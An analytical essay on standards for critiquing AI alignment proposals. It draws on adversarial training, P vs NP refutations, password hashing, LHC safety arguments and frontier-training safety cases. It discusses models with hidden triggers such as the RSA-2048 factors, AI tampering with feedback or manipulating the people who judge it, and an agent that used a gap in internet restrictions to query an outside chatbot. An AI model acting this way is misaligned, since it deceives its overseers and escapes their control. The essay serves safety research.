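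The commenter accepted the explanation but still couldn't have applied the method, because it takes so much discretion. That discretion matters more for a reviewer than for Christiano, who is mostly trying to convince himself. A critic who dislikes a proposal can stop asking for detail as soon as his story sounds good. One remedy would be to let the builder choose, say, three points at which the critic has to add detail. The builder should choose them because the builder knows where the story looks weakest. If one of a story's 20 details is impossible, three random checks would find it only 15 percent of the time.

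This standard catches failures that depend on plans too clever for the critic to write down, as long as he understands the process that would produce them, but it misses failures from processes he doesn't know about. The builder can reply by showing that a step in the process wouldn't happen, or that training would find some harmless model more easily than the one in the story.

### Conditions without an example

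Sometimes a critic can say exactly when a system would fail and still be unable to produce a case. Christiano's example involves adversarial training, in which developers train a second model, the adversary, to find inputs that make the first model behave unacceptably, and then penalize the first model for what it did. (An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything interesting. The aim is to prevent things like deception.)

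Suppose the first model behaves well until it sees the still unknown prime factors of RSA-2048, the huge number in the debate example. The adversary may fully understand this but be unable to trigger the misbehavior, because it would have to factor the number first. If somebody publishes the factors after the model is in use, the model will act against its users. A developer who tells the adversary to either produce a bad input or accept that the model is safe will be wrongly reassured.

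Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe a kind of input without producing one. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) calls the description a *pseudo-input* and develops the idea. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be a pseudo-input. Christiano wants two things from pseudo-inputs:

1. It should still be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
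2. If there is one on which the model would behave unacceptably, the adversary should be able to find it easily.

The first requirement rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". No model can behave well on inputs that the adversary has defined as the ones where the model behaves badly. Critics of alignment proposals should avoid the same kind of description, since "it will fail in the situations it can't handle" is true of every proposal.

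Hubinger would rather weight the descriptions than ban some of them. He multiplies two probabilities:

P(the condition arises in use) × P(unacceptable behavior, given the condition)

If the factors have a 1 percent chance of appearing while the model is in use, and the model then has a 90 percent chance of misbehaving, the risk from this condition is 0.9 percent. A description like "inputs that would make it kill everyone" no longer counts against a good model, because such inputs would almost never come up.

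The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody can run the model on inputs they can't produce, so they have to estimate it from the model's internals. ARC has made progress on a much easier version of this problem. One of its algorithms analyses the weights of a simple kind of network to estimate its average output over random inputs, and does so more efficiently than running the network on a sample of inputs. But the algorithm's accuracy is averaged over many networks with random weights, so it is weak evidence about how well the algorithm would work on a single trained network that behaves dangerously on rare inputs.

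RSA-2048 is one of many conditions that are easier to recognize than to produce. A model might misbehave only after a certain date, or only when it is sure that nobody can switch it off. Testers can describe that last situation but can't safely create it. Some conditions may never be met. The function SHA-512 turns any file into a string of 512 bits, and a model could misbehave only when given a file that produces 512 zeros. People strongly suspect that such a file exists, but nobody has proved it, so even a reviewer who asked only for proof that a bad input exists would have to approve this model.

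A description of the conditions is no help with a model that fails at random. Suppose it has the same small chance of misbehaving on every input, and the reviewer starts out thinking that any value of that chance is equally likely. If the model has behaved acceptably on m inputs in training, the probability that it misbehaves at least once on the next n inputs is

n / (m + n + 1)

After a million good results, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1 percent over the next thousand uses, but 50 percent over the next million. The only remedy is more testing, or a system that can survive an occasional failure. Critics may also overlook a condition under which the model fails because the model's computation obscures it, since it is hard in general to tell whether two complicated circuits compute the same thing.

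If a critic describes a condition, the builder can penalize the model for what it would do under that condition or try to prevent the condition. The builder shouldn't be able to dismiss the objection by asking the critic for an input that meets the condition, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

### Arguments that prove too much

A critic can also show that the builder's reasoning, if it worked, would establish something known to be false. The reasoning must then contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it.

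Complexity theorists rely on this when someone claims to have solved their most famous problem, whether P equals NP. Roughly, P is the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts think NP is larger, but nobody has proved it. One problem in NP, 3SAT, asks whether a long list of conditions, each involving three variables, can all be satisfied at once. Nobody knows a fast way to solve 3SAT, but computers can quickly solve 2SAT, the version with two variables per condition.

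In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recommends asking the author of a new proof why it doesn't work for 2SAT. A proof that worked just as well for 2SAT would wrongly show that an easy problem is hard. Aaronson was pretty sure that this check had refuted every attempt he had seen.

Aaronson wrote his list in 2010, after the mathematician Vinay Deolalikar emailed colleagues a proof that ran to 103 pages, according to MIT News' *3 questions*. Aaronson bet $200,000 that the proof was wrong before anyone had found the error, and other researchers identified serious flaws within days. He later apologized for betting instead of giving his reasons. Unlike the bet, which showed how confident he was, the list gave people signs they could look for in the next proof.

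On August 11, 2017, Blum (2017) made another serious attempt in *A Solution of the P versus NP Problem*, claiming to have extended celebrated results from the 1980s. Those results showed that certain functions need enormous circuits if the circuits contain only AND and OR gates. If the same were true of circuits that can also contain NOT gates, P and NP would be different. On August 17, *on the edge of eclipses and pnp* (2017), a post on the computer scientist Dick Lipton's blog, raised what it called an issue, not a flaw, with the structure of the 38-page argument.

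According to Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, experts had agreed by the end of that week that the proof was beyond repair. A function that Éva Tardos constructed in the 1980s settled the matter. Known methods show that this function needs enormous circuits without NOT gates, but it has small circuits with them. If Blum's proof worked, it would also show that Tardos's function has no small circuits even with NOT gates, so the proof had to be wrong somewhere. An anonymous commenter on another website then traced the error to the proof of Blum's Theorem 6.

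On August 30, Blum withdrew the paper with the comment "The proof is wrong", and said he needed time to explain the mistake precisely. He published the explanation on October 11 as *The mistake in “A Solution of the P versus NP Problem”* (Blum, 2017). He begins by saying that the proof of Theorem 6 "has to be wrong" because of Tardos's function, and only then identifies the error. He had rewritten the formulas to remove negated variables, and so lost a property that the proofs from the 1980s need.

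A reviewer would have been wrong to tell the critics to name the faulty line or withdraw their objection, and also wrong to conclude from the objection that P equals NP. The objection refuted Blum's argument but left his conclusion as likely as it was before he wrote the paper. If a critic refutes a safety argument in the same way, the reviewer should judge the proposal as she would have without that argument.

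The builder can reply by explaining why his reasoning doesn't apply to the awkward case. Blum did this for another well-known function, Perfect Matching, but he didn't discuss Tardos's function.

Sometimes the absurd conclusion is unlikely but not known to be false. Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* discusses the mathematician Friedland's claim to have found a fast way to tell whether two networks have the same structure. Somebody argued that his approach, if sound, would have implied that P equals NP. Since nobody has proved that P and NP differ, this was strong evidence of a mistake but not a proof of one. The claim did turn out to be wrong. Other signs on Aaronson's list are weaker still. One is that the authors don't use TeX, the standard software for mathematical papers, but Aaronson admits that two pioneers of quantum computing, David Deutsch and Lov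 Grover, have written breakthrough papers without it.

The method also needs a suitable counterexample, and there isn't always one. When another claimed proof that P and NP differ appeared in 2020, Chow (2020), in *Insignificant Choice Polynomial Time*, called it "surely wrong" but could see "no a priori reason" why it had to be, so someone would have to read the paper closely. Chow still suggested asking the author whether his method would also solve a related problem about networks. If so, known hard cases of that problem might help expose the error.

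To use this standard against an alignment proposal, a critic needs a system that everyone agrees is unsafe. Suppose a builder argues that his model is safe because it passed 10,000 tests, and the critic knows of an earlier model that passed the same tests and later deceived its users. The same argument would have implied that the earlier model was safe, so the builder has to explain how his model differs.

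People in alignment often can't agree on what would count as absurd. In the discussion about the diamond, Demski argued that a large enough network will already contain, by chance, a part that pursues the reward itself, so training has to work specifically against that part. TurnTrout objected that this argument applies to every possible training signal, even a perfect one, so none would be safe. He doubted that Demski believed this. A third commenter readily accepted that training signals don't work and thought this might be the cleanest explanation for why alignment is so hard. By contrast, nobody could have defended Blum by accepting that Tardos's function has no small circuits, because there is a proof that it does.

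### Difficulties that recur

Under the remaining standard, the critic must show that several earlier proposals had the same kind of problem and that nothing in the new proposal prevents it. Meeting this standard takes the most preparation, because someone must first have found how the earlier proposals fail.

In Demski's example, any feedback people use to teach an AI fits both what they meant to teach and the goal of getting good feedback. An AI with that goal may manipulate its sensors or the people who judge it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI gets feedback only on the situation it is in, so it can never learn that tampering with the feedback is bad. Everitt and colleagues proposed a partial solution in which people can also judge hypothetical situations and give a low score to one in which the AI tampers. But Demski points out that the AI might then try to manipulate the people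 who do the judging in the other situation, so the same difficulty remains.

In an online argument with Christiano, another researcher made the general case for objections like this. He argued that someone who concentrates on a single failure of a single proposal will describe the problem too narrowly, perhaps in a way that has nothing to do with most other proposals. He thought it better to compare similar-looking failures across many proposals and try to describe what they have in common. Once people have a sense of where the bottleneck is, he said, they should mostly ignore proposals that don't address it, apart from an occasional spot check, even before anyone has defined the bottleneck properly. He compared people who won't act on such a pattern to someone who claims to have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial is complete.

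Christiano accepted some of this. He wanted concrete examples of a difficulty and of how it defeats particular approaches, though they didn't have to be formal, and he agreed that people should generalize once they have a collection of them. But he thought the "sharp left turn" hadn't come from any such collection. This is the idea that an AI's abilities will at some point spread far beyond what it was trained on while its good behavior doesn't. Existing proposals fail for more basic reasons, so nobody had seen a proposal survive those and then fail for this one. He also said that anyone who has found a real pattern should be able to show it in any particular case. He compared his opponents to someone who tells cryptographers to stop fixing a known attack because the real difficulty is that "security is hard".

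Another participant worried that people could spend forever trying to define a difficulty that doesn't exist. The researcher who had defended patterns replied that people usually notice a pattern only after several failures, and that trying to define it gives them many chances to find out that it isn't there.

This seems a reasonable test for reviewers too. A critic's objection deserves weight if he can point to the failures he is generalizing from, even if he can't describe fully how the new proposal would fail. Without such examples he may still be right, but he is offering a theory about future systems and needs to argue for it in some other way.

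The reviewer should also check how many of the failures are independent. Suppose eight proposals have all run into the same problem. If she adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as she did for a critic with a short record, she gets a 90 percent chance that the next similar proposal will run into it too. But if the eight are successive versions of one builder's idea, they may be worth little more than a single failure, which would give 67 percent. She should also ask about proposals that didn't have the problem, because a critic looking for a pattern may not mention them.

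An objection of this kind catches old flaws in new designs, even if nobody has ever described those flaws precisely. It misses new flaws, and it doesn't apply to the first proposal of its kind because there are no earlier ones to compare it with. The builder's best reply is to point to a relevant difference between his proposal and the ones that failed.

### The five standards applied to human feedback

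Christiano's camera proposal already has a failure story, so it is a convenient case for comparing the standards.

| Standard | Objection to the camera proposal | A reply the builder could make | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful assumption | People may not be able to tell from a video whether a future is good | Measure how often videos fool them, or give them other information | A false assumption that nobody has noticed |
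| Mechanism with a plausible ending | The AI searches for high ratings and can predict things that people can't see, so it may find a bad plan that looks good | Argue that the search is too weak to find such a plan | A failure produced by an unknown process |
| Conditions without an example | It will fail if it finds a way to control what the cameras show that people wouldn't recognize | Penalize it for what it would do then, or keep it from affecting the cameras | A random failure, or a condition nobody has described |
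| Argument that proves too much | If high ratings show that a plan is safe, then a convincing fake is safe too | Add a premise that is true of good plans and false of fakes | A bad argument with no known counterexample |
| Recurring difficulty | Other systems trained on feedback could also do well by manipulating it | Show what makes this system different | A new kind of failure |

Adding a second camera would solve the problem in a critic's story about a photograph in front of the lens, but it would address none of the five objections in the table. These objections are harder to patch because they leave out the details that a builder can change without changing anything important. That may also make it harder for the builder to know when he has dealt with them. He can check whether a photograph still fools the system, but he has no equally simple way to check whether people can judge the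 future from videos.

If the critic is right that the argument from high ratings proves too much, the reviewer has lost a reason to trust the proposal, but she hasn't learned that the AI will fake anything. The mechanism claim gives her a reason to expect that it will.

### Whether a mechanism is enough

If reviewers accepted mechanism claims, critics could report failures they can't describe in full, so their silence would be stronger evidence that a proposal is sound. How much stronger depends on how often critics make convincing mechanism claims about sound proposals.

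Suppose that 100 of 200 proposals are flawed, and that critics will never find a failure story for 30 of the flawed ones but can name a mechanism for half of those 30. The reviewer rejects every proposal the critics object to.

| What critics may report | Sound proposals rejected by mistake | Flawed proposals that survive | Sound proposals that survive | Chance that a survivor is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
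| Stories only | 0% | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Stories and mechanisms | 0% | 15 | 100 | 13% |
| Stories and mechanisms | 30% | 15 | 70 | 18% |
| Stories and mechanisms | 50% | 15 | 50 | 23% |

In the last row, the looser standard leaves the reviewer no more confident that a surviving proposal is sound, because it halves the number of both sound and flawed survivors. It may still be worthwhile if a flawed proposal would do far more harm than a sound one would do good. She could also lose fewer sound proposals by treating a mechanism claim as evidence, weighted by the critic's record, instead of as grounds for automatic rejection.

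In every row, though, 15 flawed proposals survive because nobody knows the process by which they would fail. The goblin critic could claim that the AI keeps track of hidden objects, because goblins know what keeping track of something is, even if they can only do it for a couple of minutes. If the AI were instead exploiting a physical effect that no goblin has discovered, he could not name the mechanism. The original problem remains, but for a smaller set of failures.

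Builders can also adapt to the new standard as they did to the old one, by revising a proposal until nobody can name a mechanism for failure. *low vs high stakes alignment* quotes a related warning from Christiano about developers who look inside a model for ways it might fail and then train it not to fail in those ways. After many rounds, they might "weed out exactly the comprehensible failures and leave the incomprehensible ones."

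Questioning assumptions can cover more failures than naming mechanisms. If a safety argument is valid and the system fails anyway, at least one of the argument's assumptions was false, however strange the failure. A critic who doubts the right assumption can therefore object to a failure that no one could explain. In the goblins' case, the critic only has to doubt that a goblin watching a video can tell where the furniture came from. But this works only if the builder has written down an argument. If the builder has offered only a design and a list of failure stories that it survives, the critic has to guess the assumptions.

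## Safety arguments that cover failures nobody has named

A builder who writes a positive safety argument can try to make it cover failures that neither he nor his critics have imagined. To do that, he has to argue from how the system works rather than from a list of possible failures. Programmers do this on a small scale when they decide how to store passwords.

### Removing an assumption

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents the case as a conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, who works in computer security. In its example, a programmer keeps users' passwords in a file so that the computer can check them, and worries that an attacker will read it. He could hide the file in a protected part of the disk, or encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. Each measure blocks an attack he has imagined. But the computer can still recover the passwords,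 and an attacker may find a way to make it do so.

Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file can't log in with what it contains. The programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file, so he is protected against every way of reading it, including ways nobody has thought of.

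Amber wonders whether hiding more keys would do as well. Coral replies that seven keys in seven places are hardly better than two, because an attacker who has found two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. The special code that hides the fourth key may even contain the bug that lets him in. (A commenter pointed out that extra keys do help if they are independent. One well-known scheme splits a key into shares held by different people, so a thief has to get at most of them.)

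Yudkowsky calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". He thinks it is the easier half of what the security expert Bruce Schneier named the security mindset, and that the harder half is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Imagining attacks isn't enough because an intelligent attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a program accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Random testing would never find one of those, but an attacker who understands the program might.

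In the camera example, a second camera is like a second hidden key, since the AI is still searching for whatever looks best on video. Yudkowsky advises never running a search that would hurt people if it found something, however sure the builder is that it will find nothing. He also argues that developers shouldn't have to guess how fast an AI could improve itself. They could make the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves, so it wouldn't matter whether the improvement took a night or a millisecond.

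He quotes a post from the blog Freedom to Tinker about "harmless failures", odd behavior that an adversary can cause but that does no direct damage. Companies that didn't want replies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com. Then somebody registered the domain and received everything sent there, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have thought carefully about what might end up at that address, or they could have avoided using it because no good could come of it. The second approach always protects you, according to the post, while the first depends on your being clever.

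"Always" is too strong, as the password file shows. Coral admits that a user may choose "password" as a password, or that an attacker may read a password from the computer's memory while the computer is checking it. Her advice is to write down the facts that the system's security depends on, without words like "enough" or "too hard" that assume the conclusion. For example:

- Every password is at least as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities (about 10¹⁵).
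- The system rejects attempts less than a second apart.
- An attacker keeps trying for less than a month, over fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

Given these facts, an attacker can make at most about 800 billion guesses, so he has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a particular password. But a commenter who used to work in security noted that the limits on guessing don't apply to someone who has stolen the file of hashes. The thief can scramble guesses on his own computers until one matches. At a billion guesses a second, he would get through all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in 13 days, which is why the commenter recommends a deliberately slow scrambling function. Hashing removed the need to assume that nobody can read the file, but it made hard-to-guess passwords more important. A critic could find this problem by asking whether each fact on the list would still protect the users after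 a theft.

Amber objects that hashing is just a cleverer idea than hers and doesn't come from a different way of thinking. Coral concedes that real categories are often fuzzy, but she still thinks there are two kinds of thinking. A commenter who had taken a class in computer security also suspected that the two kinds lie on a continuum, because the exam scores in the class had a single peak, and an ability that people either have or lack might produce two. The commenter added that many organizations lack even ordinary paranoia. At one company, an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the safe version, a mistake that a search of the code would have revealed.

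The commenter is probably right about people, but a reviewer can judge a defense without knowing what kind of mind produced it. She can ask which assumptions a change removes and which it adds. By that test, hashing is much better than a second key, although it is only one step.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists have used an argument of this kind to rule out the possibility that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would destroy the Earth. Before it began colliding protons, some people feared that the collisions might produce something catastrophic, in particular a microscopic black hole, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

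Physicists could answer each fear about the LHC with a theory of the object in question, and they also had an argument that didn't require listing the possible dangers. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008) points out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, and that some of these collisions have more energy than the LHC's. Cosmic rays also hit the Sun and other stars. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star by any process, known or unknown, it should have happened many times.

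The argument works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters, and physicists have found several ways they might not.

A cosmic ray usually hits something almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and may fly straight through the Earth. When two beams collide head-on, they can produce something slow enough to stay. This weakness in the cosmic-ray argument came up in the safety review for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, the physicists Dar, De Rujula and colleagues resolved it by considering cosmic rays that collide in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, new stars would absorb them, and some of those stars would be destroyed. Astronomers see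 too few exploding stars for this to be common, so the physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relies on similar evidence from interstellar space and from the Moon, where cosmic rays have also been hitting the surface for billions of years.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if most planets were destroyed, everyone alive would be on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers should be on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

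Black holes needed more work. Earlier papers had assumed that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had ever observed this. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a case with three parts, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would decay quickly.
2. If they were stable and electrically charged, matter would slow them down, so the Earth would already have trapped some made by cosmic rays. Only black holes that shed their charge would be a new danger, and a black hole that sheds its charge but doesn't decay probably contradicts known physics.
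3. If stable, neutral black holes were possible anyway, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or grow so fast that they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes gaps in the last part, too. Neutron stars are dense enough to trap a black hole, but their strong magnetic fields may slow the cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs are less dense, and some also have strong magnetic fields, so only certain white dwarfs are good evidence. Giddings and Mangano still concluded that "there is no risk of any significance whatsoever from such black holes."

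The repairs made the argument more reliable but less general. A vacuum bubble would spread at the speed of light however fast the particles that started it were moving, so the gap about speed doesn't matter for vacuum bubbles or for any unknown danger that worked in a similar way. But to cover slow products, physicists had to say what the product was. Galactic magnetic fields slow a strangelet because it is charged, and a white dwarf is good evidence only about objects it can stop. The original argument doesn't rule out a slow LHC product that nobody has described, and the repairs may not either.

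### When the argument itself may be wrong

Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even if that is what the argument implies, nobody can be that sure the argument is right. Ord and colleagues express the problem in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

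P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and the reviewer thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, she thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The table shows the results for other numbers if the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument stays at one in a thousand.

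| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

A possible flaw in the argument hardly matters when the stated risk is high. When the stated risk is already tiny, lowering it further achieves nothing, as the third row shows. Finding another argument for the same conclusion would help more. The last row shows the effect of two arguments that each have an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed. This is why Giddings and Mangano's three-part case is better than a single long one, though its parts share some physics and so aren't fully independent.

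Assuming that one in a thousand arguments is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet calculation for RHIC took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent, far higher than the risk the calculation was meant to rule out.

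The other number, P(X | not A), is much harder to estimate. It is the chance of catastrophe from whatever the argument failed to rule out, so it raises the same difficulties as the catch-all. Ord and colleagues calculate that for the LHC it would have to be below 0.15 percent if people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They thought it overly bold to assume this without an argument. A physicist might reasonably answer that the probability is much lower, since a mistake in a safety report doesn't make a black hole dangerous, but somebody would need to check that argument too.

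Some people object that this reasoning would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. So even they need more than a bare doubt before they worry, and the LHC critics had offered more by naming mechanisms, however unlikely.

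### Mistakes nobody thought of

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954, made a modelling error. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They understood the relevant theory. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century, when he calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. A critic could have caught the bomb designers' mistake by asking about each ingredient, but Kelvin's critics could not have named radioactivity.

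Cryptography has positive safety arguments that are more rigorous than either of these, but they too can leave something out. A security proof for an encryption scheme typically shows that anyone who can break it could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is extremely hard. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented, because it doesn't mention particular attacks. But it has to specify what the attacker can see, usually the messages that go in and out.

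In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that attackers can also learn from how long a computer takes. A simple RSA program works through the secret key one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. That multiplication takes slightly longer for some messages than for others, so an attacker who times enough messages can work out the key bit by bit without solving the hard problem. Versions of RSA that come with a security proof are just as vulnerable if the program's running time leaks information about the key, because the proofs, though valid, cover only attackers who don't measure running time.

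Programmers can now write code that takes the same time to run whatever the key is. This deals with timing attacks, but attackers have also recovered keys by measuring how much power a device uses. A system with a valid proof can therefore still fail in a way nobody imagined, if the failure depends on something that nobody put in the model.

The proof is still worth having because it shows that the mathematics is safe unless the hard problem turns out to be easy, so critics can concentrate on how the real computer differs from the one in the proof. They are much more likely to notice such a difference than to anticipate every attack.

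An alignment proposal won't come with a risk of one in a billion, but the formula still applies. Suppose a reviewer would put the chance of failure at 30 percent if the builder gave no argument. He then gives one that would reduce the risk to 1 percent if sound, and she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it's flawed. If a flawed argument leaves her where she started, the total is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068

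The argument has cut the risk from 30 percent to about 7, a large improvement but still far from the 1 percent the builder claims. To get much lower, he should reduce the 20 percent, for example by having other people check his assumptions.

### Estimating catastrophe from a model's weights

A researcher at ARC, writing for himself, describes a plan for calculating how often an AI model would behave catastrophically, even if nobody has found a single input that makes it do so. The plan has four steps:

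1. Watch the model during training and record structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Use this record to improve an algorithm that estimates the model's behavior from its weights.
3. Combine the algorithm with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

ARC's rule for such algorithms is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The researcher illustrates the rule by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 do, an ordinary sampling estimate would be 60 percent. An estimate that follows ARC's rule starts from a reason to expect half and uses the 100 results only for those 100 numbers, so it barely moves from 50 percent. If the true share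 were far from half, there would have to be a mathematical reason, and the estimator would need to be given that reason.

For the same reason, ARC wouldn't conclude from a model's good behavior in 100 tests that it is safe. Training shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so its behavior in tests may be misleading. Christiano hoped to be able to explain why nobody can tell a failure story about a model, and the plan could help with that if it worked.

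The estimator would have to work for the particular model that someone wants to use, whereas ARC's best algorithm so far is accurate on average over networks with random weights. It would also have to be accurate for very small probabilities. If a model fails once in a million uses, an estimate that could be off by one in a thousand can't distinguish it from a model that never fails. Researchers could test an estimator by hiding a rare trigger for bad behavior in a model and giving the model to colleagues who don't know the trigger. With a good estimator, the colleagues should be able to tell roughly how often the model will misbehave.

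The estimate also has to stay accurate while developers train the model against it. Otherwise training may lower the estimate by producing dangers that the estimator misses, much as a builder can patch a proposal until critics can't name another failure.

The estimate could still miss unimagined failures because of gaps or mistakes in the descriptions it depends on. If the description of likely inputs leaves out the day somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048, the estimate won't include what the model does on that day. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, and a catastrophe nobody has thought of might get a good score. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of ARC's work. He also admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it, and says that continued failure to find good examples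 would be "a huge red flag."

### Safety cases for training

AI companies can't wait for such an estimate before they train their next models, but they could write safety cases instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

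In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI admits that making one as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes.

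*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The safety case must cover how training keeps the model aligned and how the company contains and monitors it. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

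This procedure puts the burden of proof on the builder. It also gives critics an argument to attack, so they should be able to object to a doubtful assumption without telling a failure story. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi isn't sure the plan would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would put the company far ahead of current practice. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November.

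To cover unimagined failures, a safety case would have to show that harm stays limited even if the model misbehaves in a way nobody predicted. Monitoring alone can't show this, because the guidelines ask for monitors that catch *known* types of misaligned behavior. Containment is more promising, since a model that can't reach the outside world can't attack it, whatever the model is trying to do. In September an OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI has since said that frontier training should have no live internet access. Removing access resembles storing hashes, in that the company no longer relies on its filters to catch every bad request. But OpenAI still has to assume that there is no other way out, and it says the attack on Hugging Face showed why it shouldn't rely on containment alone.

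The safety case would also have to show that the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if there is also a 2 percent chance of something that defeats all of them, such as a model that understands the company's systems better than its staff do, the chance that all three fail is about 2.1 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce the risk.

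Finally, the reviewers can check whether the safety case proves too much, for instance by asking whether the same reasoning would have justified approving the July evaluation in which agents attacked Hugging Face.
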